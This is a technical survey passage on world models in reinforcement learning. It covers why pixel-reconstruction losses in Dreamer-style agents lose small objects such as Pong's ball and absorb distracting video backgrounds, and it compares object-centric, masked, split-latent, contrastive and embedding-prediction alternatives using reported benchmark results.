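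Lu and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't have to be accurate everywhere because it keeps being trained. During normal training, the agent plays the real game, and the model trains on the new experience before the policy improves further. If the policy learns a trick that works only in the model, such as winning points when the ball vanishes, the agent will soon try it in the real game and fail. Training on that failure corrects the model. The model therefore only needs to be accurate for play close to that of the current policy, and the researchers compare it to a "local data augmentor", which supplies variations on recent experience. A frozen model gets no such corrections, so a new policy can keep exploiting its errors.

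To test this, they froze the world models at different points in training. The agents kept playing the real game, collecting experience and training their policies, and only the world model stopped updating. Every run lasted 1.5 times as long as normal training. Without freezing, DreamerV3 finished with a score of 1.0. It finished with −19.0 when the model was frozen halfway through normal training, and −21.0 when it was frozen at three quarters or at the end.

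The last of these results strongly supports the explanation in DreamerV3's case, because the difficulty of learning from scratch can't account for it. The policy had already completed normal training, presumably scoring around −5.5, as in the main run, before further practice in the frozen model ruined it.

The other agents fit this pattern less well. DIAMOND ended between 11.4 and 16.2 with a frozen model, compared with 20.8 without freezing, and TWISTER also declined, though less consistently. Simulus did slightly better with a frozen model than without. STORM finished at −7.2 when its model froze halfway but at 20.0 when it froze at the end. Lu and colleagues conclude that continual updating explains only part of the gap. The Simulus results suggest that a frozen model can be good enough to maintain a competent policy but not to train a new one.

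Work on robots supports the same conclusion. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of learned robot world models, practice inside the best model raised success above that of a policy trained by supervised fine-tuning, from 43.75% to 75.00% at clicking a bell and from 55.08% to 70.70% at adjusting a bottle. Policies trained in the real simulator still did better. The Dreamer 4 agent that found diamonds also practised only in its model, after learning to imitate recorded play. A world model can therefore be useful even if an agent can't learn Pong from scratch in it, though DreamerV3's freezing result shows that a head start is not always enough.

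### The price of a missing ball

Even if small objects aren't the whole problem, squared error does give a model little reason to keep them. Take a greyscale frame of 64 by 64 pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1, and a ball that covers two pixels and differs from the background by 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from Pong. If the decoder leaves the ball out, the squared error is

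$$2 \times 0.6^2 = 0.72$$

An error of size $e$ in the brightness of every pixel costs the same when

$$4096\,e^2 = 0.72, \qquad e \approx 0.013$$

Erasing the ball therefore adds no more to the loss than making the whole picture 1.3% too bright, a change few viewers would notice, even though nobody can play Pong without the ball. The added loss is also proportional to the square of the ball's contrast with the background, so omitting a ball with half the contrast adds only a quarter as much. DreamerV2 shrinks its Atari frames from 84 by 84 to 64 by 64 pixels before encoding them, which can blur a tiny ball into the background.

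Storing the ball's position also adds to the loss, because the KL terms penalise information that the prior didn't predict. DreamerV2's image loss is half the squared error, so omitting the two-pixel example ball adds 0.36 nats per frame. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of 4,096 positions, its position carries 12 bits, or 8.3 nats. DreamerV2's Atari settings give the KL loss a weight of 0.1 and apply a fifth of that to the encoder, so the penalty is about 0.17. Storing the two-pixel ball is therefore just worthwhile, but storing a one-pixel ball of the same contrast would save only 0.18, roughly the same as the penalty. A ball usually moves predictably, so the penalty shrinks once the prior has learned to follow it. The incentive to store the ball is weakest early in training, before the prior has learned anything about it.

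Hafner and colleagues hypothesized that DreamerV2 scored low at Video Pinball because the ball is only one pixel, but they did not test this, and their own results give some reasons to doubt it. DreamerV2 matched Rainbow at Pong, with 20 points each, and beat it at Breakout by 312 to 120, although both games have small balls. It also did badly at Star Gunner, scoring 7,800 against Rainbow's 57,909. Video Pinball stands out in their comparison partly because they divide each score by the difference between a human's score and a random player's, which is only 1,411 points in that game.

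DreamerV3's much higher score at the game also exceeds the 775,304 that Hafner and colleagues list for MuZero, which learns its model without reconstructing images. The reconstruction loss may still make the model learn the ball more slowly, which would matter much more in Atari100K than over 200 million steps.

Researchers saw this problem before Dreamer played Atari. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimPLe, an agent that learned from predicted video. Its most common failure on hard games was that very small but important objects, such as the bullets in *Atlantis* and *Battle Zone*, tended to disappear. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (2021), an Atari model trained by pixel reconstruction failed to capture the foreground at all, and most of its encoded states converged to a single point.

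SimPLe addressed this by clipping the loss. Once a pixel's error falls below a threshold, that pixel stops producing a gradient, so training no longer refines background pixels that are already close to correct. The threshold for squared error was 10. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, this ignores errors below about 1.2% of the range, close to the brightness error in the example. Kaiser and colleagues found clipping crucial, and it doesn't require knowing where the ball is. Their model sometimes predicted Pong perfectly for up to 50 steps. At other times the ball split in two, but the agent could still reach the maximum score, so even obvious errors in the decoded frames may do little harm to the policy.

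### A separate loss for the ball

Lu and colleagues instead added a loss for the ball alone, which they call concept-guided spatial regularization (CGSReg). A mask $m$ is 1 for the image values that belong to the ball and 0 elsewhere. With $x$ as the real image and $\hat{x}$ as the decoded one, the added term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CGSReg}} = \frac{\sum_p m_p (x_p - \hat{x}_p)^2}{\max\big(1, \sum_p m_p\big)}$$

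where $p$ runs over all image values. Dividing by the size of the mask gives the average error within the ball, so a small ball counts as much as a large one. The "max" prevents division by zero when no ball is on the screen. The full loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CGSReg}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}$$

DreamerV3 sums its image error instead of averaging it, so the researchers multiplied the new term by the number of image values, 12,288 for a 64-by-64 colour frame. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the average error in the ball counts a tenth as much as the average error in the whole frame. Each value in a two-pixel ball therefore gets roughly 200 times its usual weight.

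The researchers made the masks with SAM2, a pretrained segmentation model, which they guided with a few hand-marked frames. They needed the masks only during training. To separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the agent's behaviour, they trained every world model on the same 100,000 recorded steps of Pong from their DIAMOND agent, with three seeds for each version. They then froze the models and trained new policies in them. This time all policies, including those trained in DreamerV3, learned from decoded images.

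The loss raised DreamerV3's average return from −19.2 to −13.4, or from about two points won per game to about eight. In the example the researchers show, the ball stayed visible, bounced off the paddle and continued on a plausible path. The loss also raised DIAMOND's return from −9.6 to −1.0, TWISTER's from −20.3 to −8.3 and Simulus's from −16.8 to −5.1. STORM stayed at −21.0, probably because its main fault was a poor response to actions, which a clearer ball doesn't fix.

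The improvement for DreamerV3 is fragile. Lu and colleagues tried three weights and chose the one with the best return in this same test, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. They also repeated the experiment on recordings from their STORM agent:

| Weight $\lambda$ | DreamerV3 trained on DIAMOND's recordings | DreamerV3 trained on STORM's recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no ball loss) | −19.2 | −18.6 |
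| 0.01 | −21.0 | −15.2 |
| 0.1 | −13.4 | −20.2 |
| 1 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

Some weight helped on each set of recordings, but the best weight for one did worse than no ball loss on the other. Someone choosing a weight in advance could easily have made the model worse. The seeds behind the −15.2 average also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.4. The recordings could matter more than the loss. Without any ball loss, Simulus scored −16.8 when trained on DIAMOND's recordings and 1.0 when trained on STORM's.

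It is also unclear whether the loss improved DreamerV3's dynamics or mainly its decoded images. A policy that learns from decoded images benefits from a clearly drawn ball even if the predictions are no better. This happened in Simulus, where the loss affected only the part that encodes and decodes images, and returns rose although the rollouts showed no clear improvement. Lu and colleagues did not test the ball loss with a policy that reads latent states, as Dreamer's own actor does, so their results don't show whether the loss helps Dreamer in its usual form.

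A more basic limit of the method is that someone has to know which object matters and be able to mark it in the image. This is easy for Pong's ball, but as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, the method doesn't extend naturally to rules or physical mechanisms that have no location on the screen.

### Models that represent objects separately

Another way to keep a small object from disappearing is to give it its own part of the latent state. Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) did this with OC-STORM, described in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. A person marks the important objects in a few frames, typically 6 to 12. A frozen segmentation network then follows each object and summarises it as a vector, and the world model learns to predict these vectors alongside the image. The ball's vector is as long as a paddle's, so the ball's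 share of the loss no longer depends on how many pixels it covers.

Adding object vectors raised STORM's average Pong score over five seeds from 18 to 21, the maximum, and DreamerV3's from 8 to 13. DreamerV3's baseline was 8 here but −5.5 in Lu and colleagues' single run, so results can vary widely between set-ups with the same limit on experience.

Zhang and colleagues divided the 26 games by whether the segmentation network could reliably find all the objects that matter. If better object tracking explains the gains, they should be concentrated in the games where the network could find those objects. STORM's results fit this pattern, with its average human-normalised score rising from 147.7% to 186.2% in those games and only from 80.8% to 83.4% in the rest. DreamerV3 improved by about an eighth in both groups, so the extra information may have helped it in some other way.

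Zhang and colleagues also write that DreamerV3 and STORM capture Atari's dynamics "almost perfectly", which is hard to reconcile with the failures that Lu and colleagues found. High scores don't show that a world model is accurate. Lu and colleagues' STORM agent scored 18.7 at Pong, yet a new policy trained in its world model could not win a single point. Zhang and colleagues' example of missing objects comes from *Hollow Knight*, a game with much richer graphics, where STORM reconstructed the background accurately but missed both the player's character and the boss it was fighting. OC-STORM can itself confuse identical objects, and its vectors are poorly suited to representing walls and open spaces, so it still needs the ordinary image.

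Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019), in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, dropped the pixel loss and trained a model to place its predicted next state close to the true one and to keep unrelated states apart. They then tested whether it could pick out the true state of a Pong game ten steps ahead from a set of alternatives. The model ranked the true state first 11.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a model based on pixel reconstruction. It had only one object slot, and versions with three and five slots did worse, so the advantage in Pong probably came from the different loss rather than from separate slots for objects.

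All of these methods except the clipped loss and Kipf and colleagues' model need a person to identify the objects. Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, modified DreamerV3 to learn which regions of the image to encode and reconstruct. A small network produces a coarse attention map from the previous latent state, and a penalty keeps the map sparse. To stop the map from going blank, a second network must predict the agent's action from the change between consecutive frames.

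Islam and Huber tested this on continuous control, where the agent's body is usually what matters. Pong could be harder because the action moves the paddle and affects the ball only when the two meet. The action-predicting network would therefore do almost as well with a map that covers the paddle but leaves out the ball.

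## Moving backgrounds and the cost of reconstructing every pixel

Pong's ball can disappear from a world model because it covers very few pixels. Scenery causes the opposite problem, because it can fill most of the frame without mattering to the task. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, noticed both problems before the first Dreamer agent existed. They trained one network only to compress and reproduce game frames, and their agent then learned from the compressed versions. The network reproduced unimportant brick patterns on the side walls in *Doom*, but failed to reproduce task-relevant tiles on the road in a car-racing game. Nothing in its training depended on the task, so details that mattered to the task got no extra weight.

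Dreamer's latent state must also predict rewards, which should help it capture information relevant to the task. But experiments with moving backgrounds show that this can help very little when the images contain a lot of irrelevant detail.

### A video behind the robot

In the standard DeepMind Control Suite, a simulated robot moves in front of a simple background. The distracting version replaces that background with clips from the "driving car" class of Kinetics 400, a large video collection. The physics, actions and rewards stay the same, so the agent needs the same information as before.

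In *DreamerPro*, Deng, Jang and Ahn (2021) tested a version of DreamerV2 and two reconstruction-free agents in both settings. Temporal Predictive Coding (TPC) uses contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell matching pairs of observations and latent states from mismatched ones. DreamerPro sorts images into learned clusters and trains the latent state to predict an image's cluster instead of its pixels. Each agent trained for a million simulator steps, and the test videos were new to it. Scores are averaged over three runs, and the maximum is 1,000.

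| Task | Dreamer, standard background | Dreamer, video | TPC, video | DreamerPro, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 840 | 30 | 444 | 349 |
| Cup Catch | 967 | 88 | 477 | 493 |
| Finger Spin | 559 | 10 | 655 | 826 |
| Reacher Easy | 721 | 82 | 462 | 641 |
| Walker Run | 737 | 35 | 161 | 394 |

Dreamer lost between 89% and 98% of its score on these tasks. In the video setting, it failed even though Deng and colleagues had raised the weight of every agent's reward loss to 1,000 to push the latent states towards the task. Some of the drop could come from the unfamiliar test videos rather than from anything missing during training, but the other two agents did far better on the same videos.

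### What the background displaces

The reconstruction loss weights every pixel equally, so a region's share of the loss depends on its size and contrast. If a robot's body covers 5% of the frame and a video playing behind it covers 80%, with similar contrast, the video can contribute 16 times as much. The decoder can store a static background in its weights, so the latent state doesn't have to describe it. But a video changes from frame to frame, and the decoder can draw it only if the latent state describes it. The prior then has to predict both the robot and the video.

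In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested whether reconstructing a moving background uses up the model's capacity. They trained Dreamer on Cheetah Run with world models of half, normal and double size. With a simple background, size made little difference, so even the smallest model had enough capacity for the robot. With the traffic video, all three did much worse, but the larger models did better than the smaller ones. Fu and colleagues concluded that the background was taking up most of the capacity. The comparison with the simple background makes this convincing, although it doesn't show whether the smaller models lacked room to store the robot or the computation to separate it from the traffic.

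The decoded frames fit this explanation. Dreamer reconstructed the video but failed to capture the robot's outline. In another environment, the agent had to push a blue block to a goal among other moving blocks, and Dreamer often confused a yellow block with the blue one in its decoded frames.

A sharp background doesn't show that the model has represented the task, because the robot is the only thing the agent controls. The robot frames could still look sharp overall, and their average pixel error might be low. It is therefore better to check the robot's limbs first, and to calculate any pixel error separately for the robot and the background. A probe for the joint angles would help show whether the latent state or only the decoder had lost the robot's pose, but Dreamer's very low scores already suggest that the actor couldn't get what it needed from the latent state.

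### Reconstructing only the relevant region

An obvious way to deal with a moving background is to leave it out of the loss. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) does this with DreamerV3, in a method called Segmentation Dreamer. The encoder still receives the whole image $x$, but the decoder has to reproduce only the masked image $m \odot x$, where $m$ is 1 for relevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The ball loss in Pong, by contrast, gave extra weight to one object but still included the rest of the picture.

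Ordinary DreamerV3 failed on all six control tasks with video backgrounds. Segmentation Dreamer, given perfect masks from the simulator, did about as well on most of them as DreamerV3 did without distractions. This is strong evidence that the reconstruction target caused the failure, because Segmentation Dreamer's encoder still received images containing the video.

The exception was Cheetah Run. Although the simulation is simple and they knew the task well, Kim and colleagues had marked only the cheetah's body as relevant and left out the ground, which affects how the cheetah moves. When they added the ground to the mask, the agent learned faster and came closer to the score reached without distractions.

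Perfect masks aren't available outside a simulator, so Kim and colleagues also used masks from pretrained segmentation models, which they adapted with one to ten labelled frames. These masks sometimes missed part of the robot, and the decoder learned to leave it out too. To correct this, they trained a second output to predict the mask from the latent state. Wherever this output marked a pixel as relevant but the segmentation model did not, they dropped that pixel from the image loss. With masks from a model adapted on a single frame, this raised the Cheetah Run score from 486 to 619 and the Walker Run score from 557 to 730.

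Frames decoded from Segmentation Dreamer are easy to read because they show the robot on an empty background. But they can't show anything the masks left out. A box placed in the robot's path wouldn't appear, even if the latent state contained its position. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for self-driving cars, where nobody can list every possible obstacle in advance.

### Splitting the latent state

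Fu and colleagues' own method, Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), tries to find the relevant region without masks from a person or a simulator. It trains two RSSMs side by side. The task model must predict the reward. The distractor model trains against a reward predictor, so that its latent state contains as little information about the reward as possible. Each has its own decoder, and a learned mask $m$, with values between 0 and 1, combines their images $\hat{x}^{+}$ and $\hat{x}^{-}$ into one reconstruction:

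$$\hat{x} = m \odot \hat{x}^{+} + (1 - m) \odot \hat{x}^{-}$$

The distractor model could satisfy these requirements by storing nothing and letting the task model reconstruct the whole image. To prevent this, Fu and colleagues added another decoder that must reconstruct the full image from the distractor model alone. The actor receives only the task model's latent state.

With traffic in the background, the task decoder shows the robot's body. In the block-pushing environment, it shows the blue block and the goal, while the distractor decoder shows the yellow and green blocks. In the Atari game *Robotank*, the task decoder emphasises the crosshair and radar and leaves out surface textures. TIA also scored higher than Dreamer on the distracting control tasks and clearly outperformed DreamerV2 on Atari games chosen because model-based agents had struggled with them.

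These images are more useful to a reader than an ordinary reconstruction because they show which parts of the scene the model has associated with reward. Where $m$ is close to zero, though, the task decoder's image $\hat{x}^{+}$ barely affects the loss, so its content there may be meaningless. It is therefore safer to interpret the masked image $m \odot \hat{x}^{+}$ than $\hat{x}^{+}$ alone.

Predicting reward can also take less information than choosing good actions. Fu and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that has to move forward. Its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but an agent may need the pose of the whole body to choose good actions. A split based on reward could therefore leave some of the pose in the distractor model, so it makes sense to decode and probe both the task model and the distractor model.

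The split can also fail completely. If the distractor model takes over the reconstruction, the task model loses the information it needs. If the distractor model captures nothing, TIA becomes ordinary Dreamer. On the control tasks, Fu and colleagues had to choose two loss weights separately for each environment. Kim and colleagues found that TIA did poorly on many of their tasks and could put everything into one of the two models even with the best settings.

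In *Denoised MDPs* (2022), Wang, Du and colleagues split the latent state by control as well as reward, keeping only information that the agent can control and that affects the reward. They report that, on a simulated robot's desk, their method identified all the noise while TIA removed none of it. However, *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) describes the method's performance with distractions as moderate and variable, and criticises it for overlooking things that affect the reward but that the agent can't control. A traffic light would be an example for a self-driving car.

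*CausalDreamer* keeps all four kinds of information in separate groups. To test the separation directly, the researchers rendered the same episodes with two different backgrounds and measured which groups changed. In two tasks, 79% and 74% of the change fell in the groups meant for reward-irrelevant information, compared with 44% and 46% in the matching parts of the original, unsplit representation. The split therefore works, but about a quarter of the change still reached the groups that predict reward. The researchers did not test whether reward-relevant information stays out of the other groups. Names such as "reward-relevant" describe how each part of the state was trained, so readers still have to check what it contains.

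### The general argument against predicting pixels

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, is the best-known advocate of predicting in latent space instead of pixels. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) summarises the case. Predicting pixels forces a model to spend capacity on texture, lighting and other fine detail that may be irrelevant to reasoning or action. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead encodes a context $x$, such as the current frame, and a target $y$, such as a later one, and predicts the target's encoding:

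$$z_x = f(x), \qquad z_y = f(y), \qquad \mathcal{L} = d\big(g(z_x, c),\, z_y\big)$$

Here $g$ is the predictor, $c$ is extra information such as the action, and $d$ measures the difference between the predicted and actual encodings. The encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves, because the model doesn't have to reconstruct them. Such a model needs another loss or constraint to stop it from giving every image the same encoding.

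Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, explain why reconstruction might neglect useful information even when a scene contains no distracting video. Their analysis starts with a linear autoencoder, which compresses an image to $K$ numbers and reconstructs it with linear maps. Its best solution is principal component analysis. This method finds directions in the space of possible images, ordered by how much the pixels vary along them, and keeps the first $K$. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, the remaining average squared error is

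$$\sum_{i > K} \lambda_i$$

The encoder therefore discards directions with little pixel variance first, however useful they are. Deep autoencoders can keep more directions, but they also learn the high-variance ones early and the low-variance ones much later, because variance falls off very steeply in natural images. The reconstructions can look good long before the encoder has learned what a recognition task needs.

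To find out where the useful information was, Balestriero and LeCun trained classifiers on filtered versions of TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs. Test accuracy was 45% with images that kept the high-variance directions, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with images that kept only low-variance directions, which held 20%. The variance percentages add up to more than 100 because the two sets of directions overlap. The conflict between reconstruction and classification was small for images without backgrounds and grew with complex backgrounds, higher resolution and finer categories. This matches Dreamer's results, where the same robot was easy to learn against a simple background and very hard against a video.

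In another experiment, they trained pairs of autoencoders that reconstructed images equally well, but only one in each pair received class labels during training. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy on ten categories ranged from 50% to almost 90%. So two models can produce equally good decoded frames even when a classifier can get much more useful information from one model's latent states than from the other's.

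That experiment also shows that reconstruction doesn't rule out a useful latent state, since an encoder with enough capacity and an additional training signal can support both good pictures and good classification. Similarly, adding a loss for object positions improved the memory of Pasukonis and colleagues' Memory Maze agents while the reconstruction loss stayed in place. Balestriero and LeCun also show that hiding patches of the input can improve what an autoencoder learns, whereas adding Gaussian noise can't in their linear analysis. Dreamer 4's tokenizer trains with hidden patches, so their argument against reconstruction may apply to it less strongly than to earlier versions. However, Balestriero and LeCun's evidence concerns the classification of still images, and a robot's controller also needs exact positions and speeds.

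Removing the pixel loss isn't enough to solve the problem. In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) trained LeWorldModel, a JEPA with no pixel loss, on images with two coloured rectangles sliding along the edges, where they never covered anything relevant. The success rate was 7% on Reacher, compared with a published 86% without rectangles, and 1% on PushT, a block-pushing task, compared with 96%. A decoder trained afterwards on the Reacher model's latent states did not reconstruct the arm at all.

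A likely reason is that the rectangles moved at constant speed. A JEPA can discard what it can't predict, but the rectangles were easy to predict. The arm is also thin and takes up little of the image. Byrd and colleagues improved the result by dividing the latent state into a part that responds to actions and a part that doesn't. Another network had to recover each action from the change in the first part, so that part had to represent the arm. This model succeeded 48% of the time on Reacher with the rectangles. A post-hoc decoder drew the arm well from the first part but only as a blur from the second. The extra requirement lowered success without rectangles to 61%, compared with 86% for LeWorldModel.

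### The case for keeping the details

All these methods need some way to decide what is relevant, and relevance depends on the task. Ha and Schmidhuber pointed out that training an image model together with a reward predictor may focus it on what matters for one task, but that the result may be useless for a new task without retraining. A reconstruction loss is wasteful partly because it keeps information with no known use yet, but that information can be valuable to a person inspecting the model. For example, a bystander walking past a robot may have no effect on the robot's reward, but a safety inspector would want to know whether the world model represents the bystander. Training the latent state to exclude everything outside the task may make that impossible to check.

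Small visual details can also matter to the agent. The paper on DIAMOND, the diffusion model that lost the paddle in some Pong rollouts, is subtitled *Visual Details Matter in Atari* and argues that compressing frames into compact discrete codes may remove details that a policy needs. The apparent conflict with the results on moving backgrounds comes partly from the difference in test environments. Many Atari games have simple, static backgrounds, so much of what changes on the screen is relevant, while in the video experiments most of the change is background traffic. The Pong scores give DIAMOND's argument only limited support, however, because Simulus, which uses discrete codes, scored slightly higher than DIAMOND in Lu and colleagues' single runs.

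Hafner and colleagues reply that free bits and a small representation loss already let one setting suit both simple and complex images. Their results support this for ordinary benchmarks, but when Kim and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with its default settings, it failed on all six tasks with video backgrounds.

A rough calculation shows why these settings are unlikely to help. Suppose a video fills 80% of a 64 by 64 colour frame, or about 9,830 values, and that a typical value differs from the background's average by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the decoder draws only the average, the squared error is

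$$9830 \times 0.2^2 \approx 393$$

A $z$ the size of DreamerV2's can hold 160 bits, or 111 nats. With the representation loss weighted at 0.1, filling it would add about 11 to the total loss if the prior gave every code equal probability. Describing even a tenth of the video's variation would reduce the squared error by 39, so the total loss would still fall. The free-bits threshold of 1 nat is too small to change this. A much larger weight on the representation loss would make the code simpler, but it would penalise unpredictable information about the robot's leg as well as about cars in the video.

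### Which latent spaces suit robots

The video experiments mostly compare whole agents, which differ in many ways besides the latent state. In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) instead changed the encoder while keeping the data and the main prediction network the same. They trained diffusion world models on BridgeV2, which contains about 60,000 recordings of a real robot arm handling objects. They used six frozen encoders. Three came from models trained to reconstruct images, and the other three were semantic encoders, which had learned to represent the content of images or videos without having to reconstruct it. They also trained decoders to turn the semantic latents back into images.

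They compared the latent spaces in several ways. They ran a fixed robot policy, OpenVLA, inside each world model and used two vision-language models to judge from the generated video whether it had succeeded. They used a small network to estimate the robot's action from the latents of real frames, to test how easily the action can be recovered. They also used a planner to search for actions that would reproduce a real change observed four steps later, and measured how far its answer was from the actions the robot had taken. The table shows the results for the smallest world models.

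| Encoder | Type | Policy success inside the model | Correlation with true action | Planning error, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | reconstruction | 16.9% | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| VA-VAE | reconstruction | 17.5% | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Cosmos | reconstruction | 24.4% | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | semantic | 34.4% | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Web-DINO | semantic | 21.2% | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| SigLIP 2 | semantic | 32.5% | 0.77 | 0.52 |

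The semantic latents did better on both measures that involve the robot's actions. Policy success is weaker evidence, because a world model that makes every attempt look successful would also score well. Policy success also varied within the semantic group, where Web-DINO did worse than Cosmos. With a larger prediction network, the reconstruction models narrowed the gap in policy success, and the VAE model produced the best video on several measures of visual quality. The VAE model still had a larger one-step planning error than the semantic models, so better video did not bring equally good information about actions. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a separate probing study that also attributes the action information in video models' latents to prediction rather than reconstruction.

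The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the training objective, because the semantic encoders use over 1,000 numbers per image patch and the reconstruction encoders use only 16 or 32. However, semantic encoders compressed to 96 numbers per patch kept most of their advantage. The results also don't transfer directly to Dreamer, because its encoder is trained together with the dynamics and reward predictor, while the encoders in this comparison were frozen.

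Nilaksh and colleagues also found that the two kinds of latent space tend to fail differently. The reconstruction models produced coherent scenes with the wrong objects or outcomes, including errors involving a white basket and a green towel. The semantic models usually kept the purpose of the action but were less accurate about geometry and contact. For example, a drawer did not open far enough. A viewer should therefore check object identity especially carefully in rollouts from reconstruction latents, and distances and contact in rollouts from semantic ones. With every encoder type, static parts of the scene stayed accurate while errors appeared in the details the robot was manipulating.

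## Dreamer without the reconstruction loss

If the reconstruction loss makes a world model store scenery, one remedy is to remove the loss, as researchers have done in several versions of Dreamer. Removing it without a replacement badly weakens the agent, but other training signals can provide much of the same benefit. The latent state is then learned without a decoder, so anyone who wants decoded frames has to train one separately.

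### Blocking the image gradients

For DreamerV2, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the image gradients or the reward gradients from reaching the latent state. With the image gradients blocked, errors in the decoded frames no longer affected what the encoder learned to store. They ran each version for 200 million frames on 55 Atari games. Their preferred score divides the agent's result in each game by the human world record, caps the ratio at 1 and averages over the games.

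| Version | Capped record score | Median score (human gamer = 1) | Games better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DreamerV2 | 0.25 | 1.64 | |
| No reward gradients | 0.24 | 1.68 | 15 / 22 / 18 |
| No image gradients | 0.01 | 0.04 | 3 / 51 / 1 |

Hafner and colleagues concluded that the world model relies heavily on image gradients and learns a general representation from the images alone. Because some games improved without the reward gradients, they also suggested that a representation not tied to past rewards may generalise better to new situations. The actor in that version still learned to pursue reward because the reward predictor still worked, although it couldn't influence what the latent state contained.

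In the ablation, rewards, episode endings and the KL terms were not enough to train DreamerV2's latent state on Atari. But the ablation removed the image loss without replacing it, so it doesn't show that the missing signal has to come from pixels.

In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) ran a similar test with a model based on DreamerV3. They used Crafter, where the standard score gives extra weight to achievements the agent rarely reaches. Without the image loss or any replacement, the model scored 3.2%, compared with a published 14.5% for DreamerV3. The two runs also differed in some training settings, but that is unlikely to account for such a large drop.

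The reconstruction loss matters less in continuous control. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) tested a modified DreamerV3 that learned its latent state only from rewards, episode endings and the KL terms. It averaged 505 points over 20 control tasks, compared with 740 for DreamerV3. Many of these tasks reward the agent at almost every step, which probably gives the encoder much more to learn from than Crafter's occasional achievements do.

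### Contrastive prediction

The earliest replacements were contrastive. The model predicts an embedding, the encoder's summary of an image, and has to match it to the right frame among several candidates. A common form of the loss, called InfoNCE, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(\hat{e}_{t+k},\, e_{t+k})\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(\hat{e}_{t+k},\, e_j)\big)}$$

where $\hat{e}_{t+k}$ is the embedding predicted for $k$ steps ahead, $e_{t+k}$ is the embedding of the frame that really followed, and sim measures similarity. The sum runs over the true frame and all the other candidates. A model that gives every image the same embedding can do no better than guess, so the loss discourages collapse.

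The first Dreamer paper tested a contrastive loss, which performed worse than reconstruction. Okada and Taniguchi's Dreaming (2021) did better. As Burchi and Timofte describe it, Dreaming predicts several steps ahead and uses altered copies of the images, so the encoder can't rely on exact pixels. DreamingV2 (2022) applied the approach to discrete latent states. Contrastive versions of Dreamer became competitive with the original on several control tasks.

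A contrastive loss can also lead the model to omit details. It rewards the model for storing whatever distinguishes the true frame from the other candidates. If the colour of a wall is enough to pick out the right frame, the model gains little by also storing the small object in front of the wall. The details a reader can later recover therefore depend partly on which other frames the training program used as candidates.

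### Predicting values and actions

MuDreamer instead adds two predictions to DreamerV3, the value (the discounted future reward) and the action that led from one step to the next. The network that predicts the action receives the previous latent state and the features of the new image. Predicting which torques moved a simulated leg, for example, requires information about where the leg was and where it is now. The network can't take the current latent state as input, because $h_t$ already includes the action, which would make the prediction trivial.

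MuDreamer averaged 785 points on the 20 control tasks, slightly more than DreamerV3. Removing the value prediction lowered the average to 629, and removing the action prediction lowered it to 648. On the 26 games of Atari100K, MuDreamer had a higher mean human-normalised score than DreamerV3 (126% against 112%) but a lower median (43% against 49%), so neither agent was clearly better.

On some tasks, MuDreamer's states collapsed to constants unless Burchi and Timofte used batch normalisation in the network that produces $z$. Batch normalisation rescales each feature using its mean and spread over a batch of training examples, which makes it hard for a feature to stay the same for every image.

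Action prediction favours things the agent moves, which is sensible for a robot. It is less useful in Crafter, where many important things on the screen don't respond directly to the latest action. Hauri and Zenke measured a Crafter score of 7.3% for MuDreamer and attributed the low score to the weak action signal.

### Predicting the next embedding

Dreamer-CDP predicts a continuous summary of the next image. Its encoder first turns each image into an embedding $u_t$, without using the recurrent state, and then combines $u_t$ with $h_t$ to produce the discrete $z_t$. A small network $g$ predicts the next embedding from the next recurrent state, which doesn't yet include the next image:

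$$\hat{u}_{t+1} = g_\phi(h_{t+1}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CDP}} = -\cos\big(\mathrm{sg}(u_{t+1}),\, \hat{u}_{t+1}\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Dreamer's KL terms already compare a prediction with the encoder's output, but for the discrete $z$. Hauri and Zenke suspected that these discrete targets limited earlier reconstruction-free versions.

To avoid collapse, they stopped gradients through the target and set the learning rate of the recurrent model and the predictor to about 67 times the encoder's. The predictions could then keep up as the embeddings slowly changed.

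| Agent | Main signal for the latent state | Crafter score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer-CDP | next embedding | 16.2% | 9.8 |
| DreamerV3 | pixels | 14.5% | 11.7 |
| MuDreamer | value and action | 7.3% | 5.6 |
| DreamerPro | image clusters | 4.7% | not reported |

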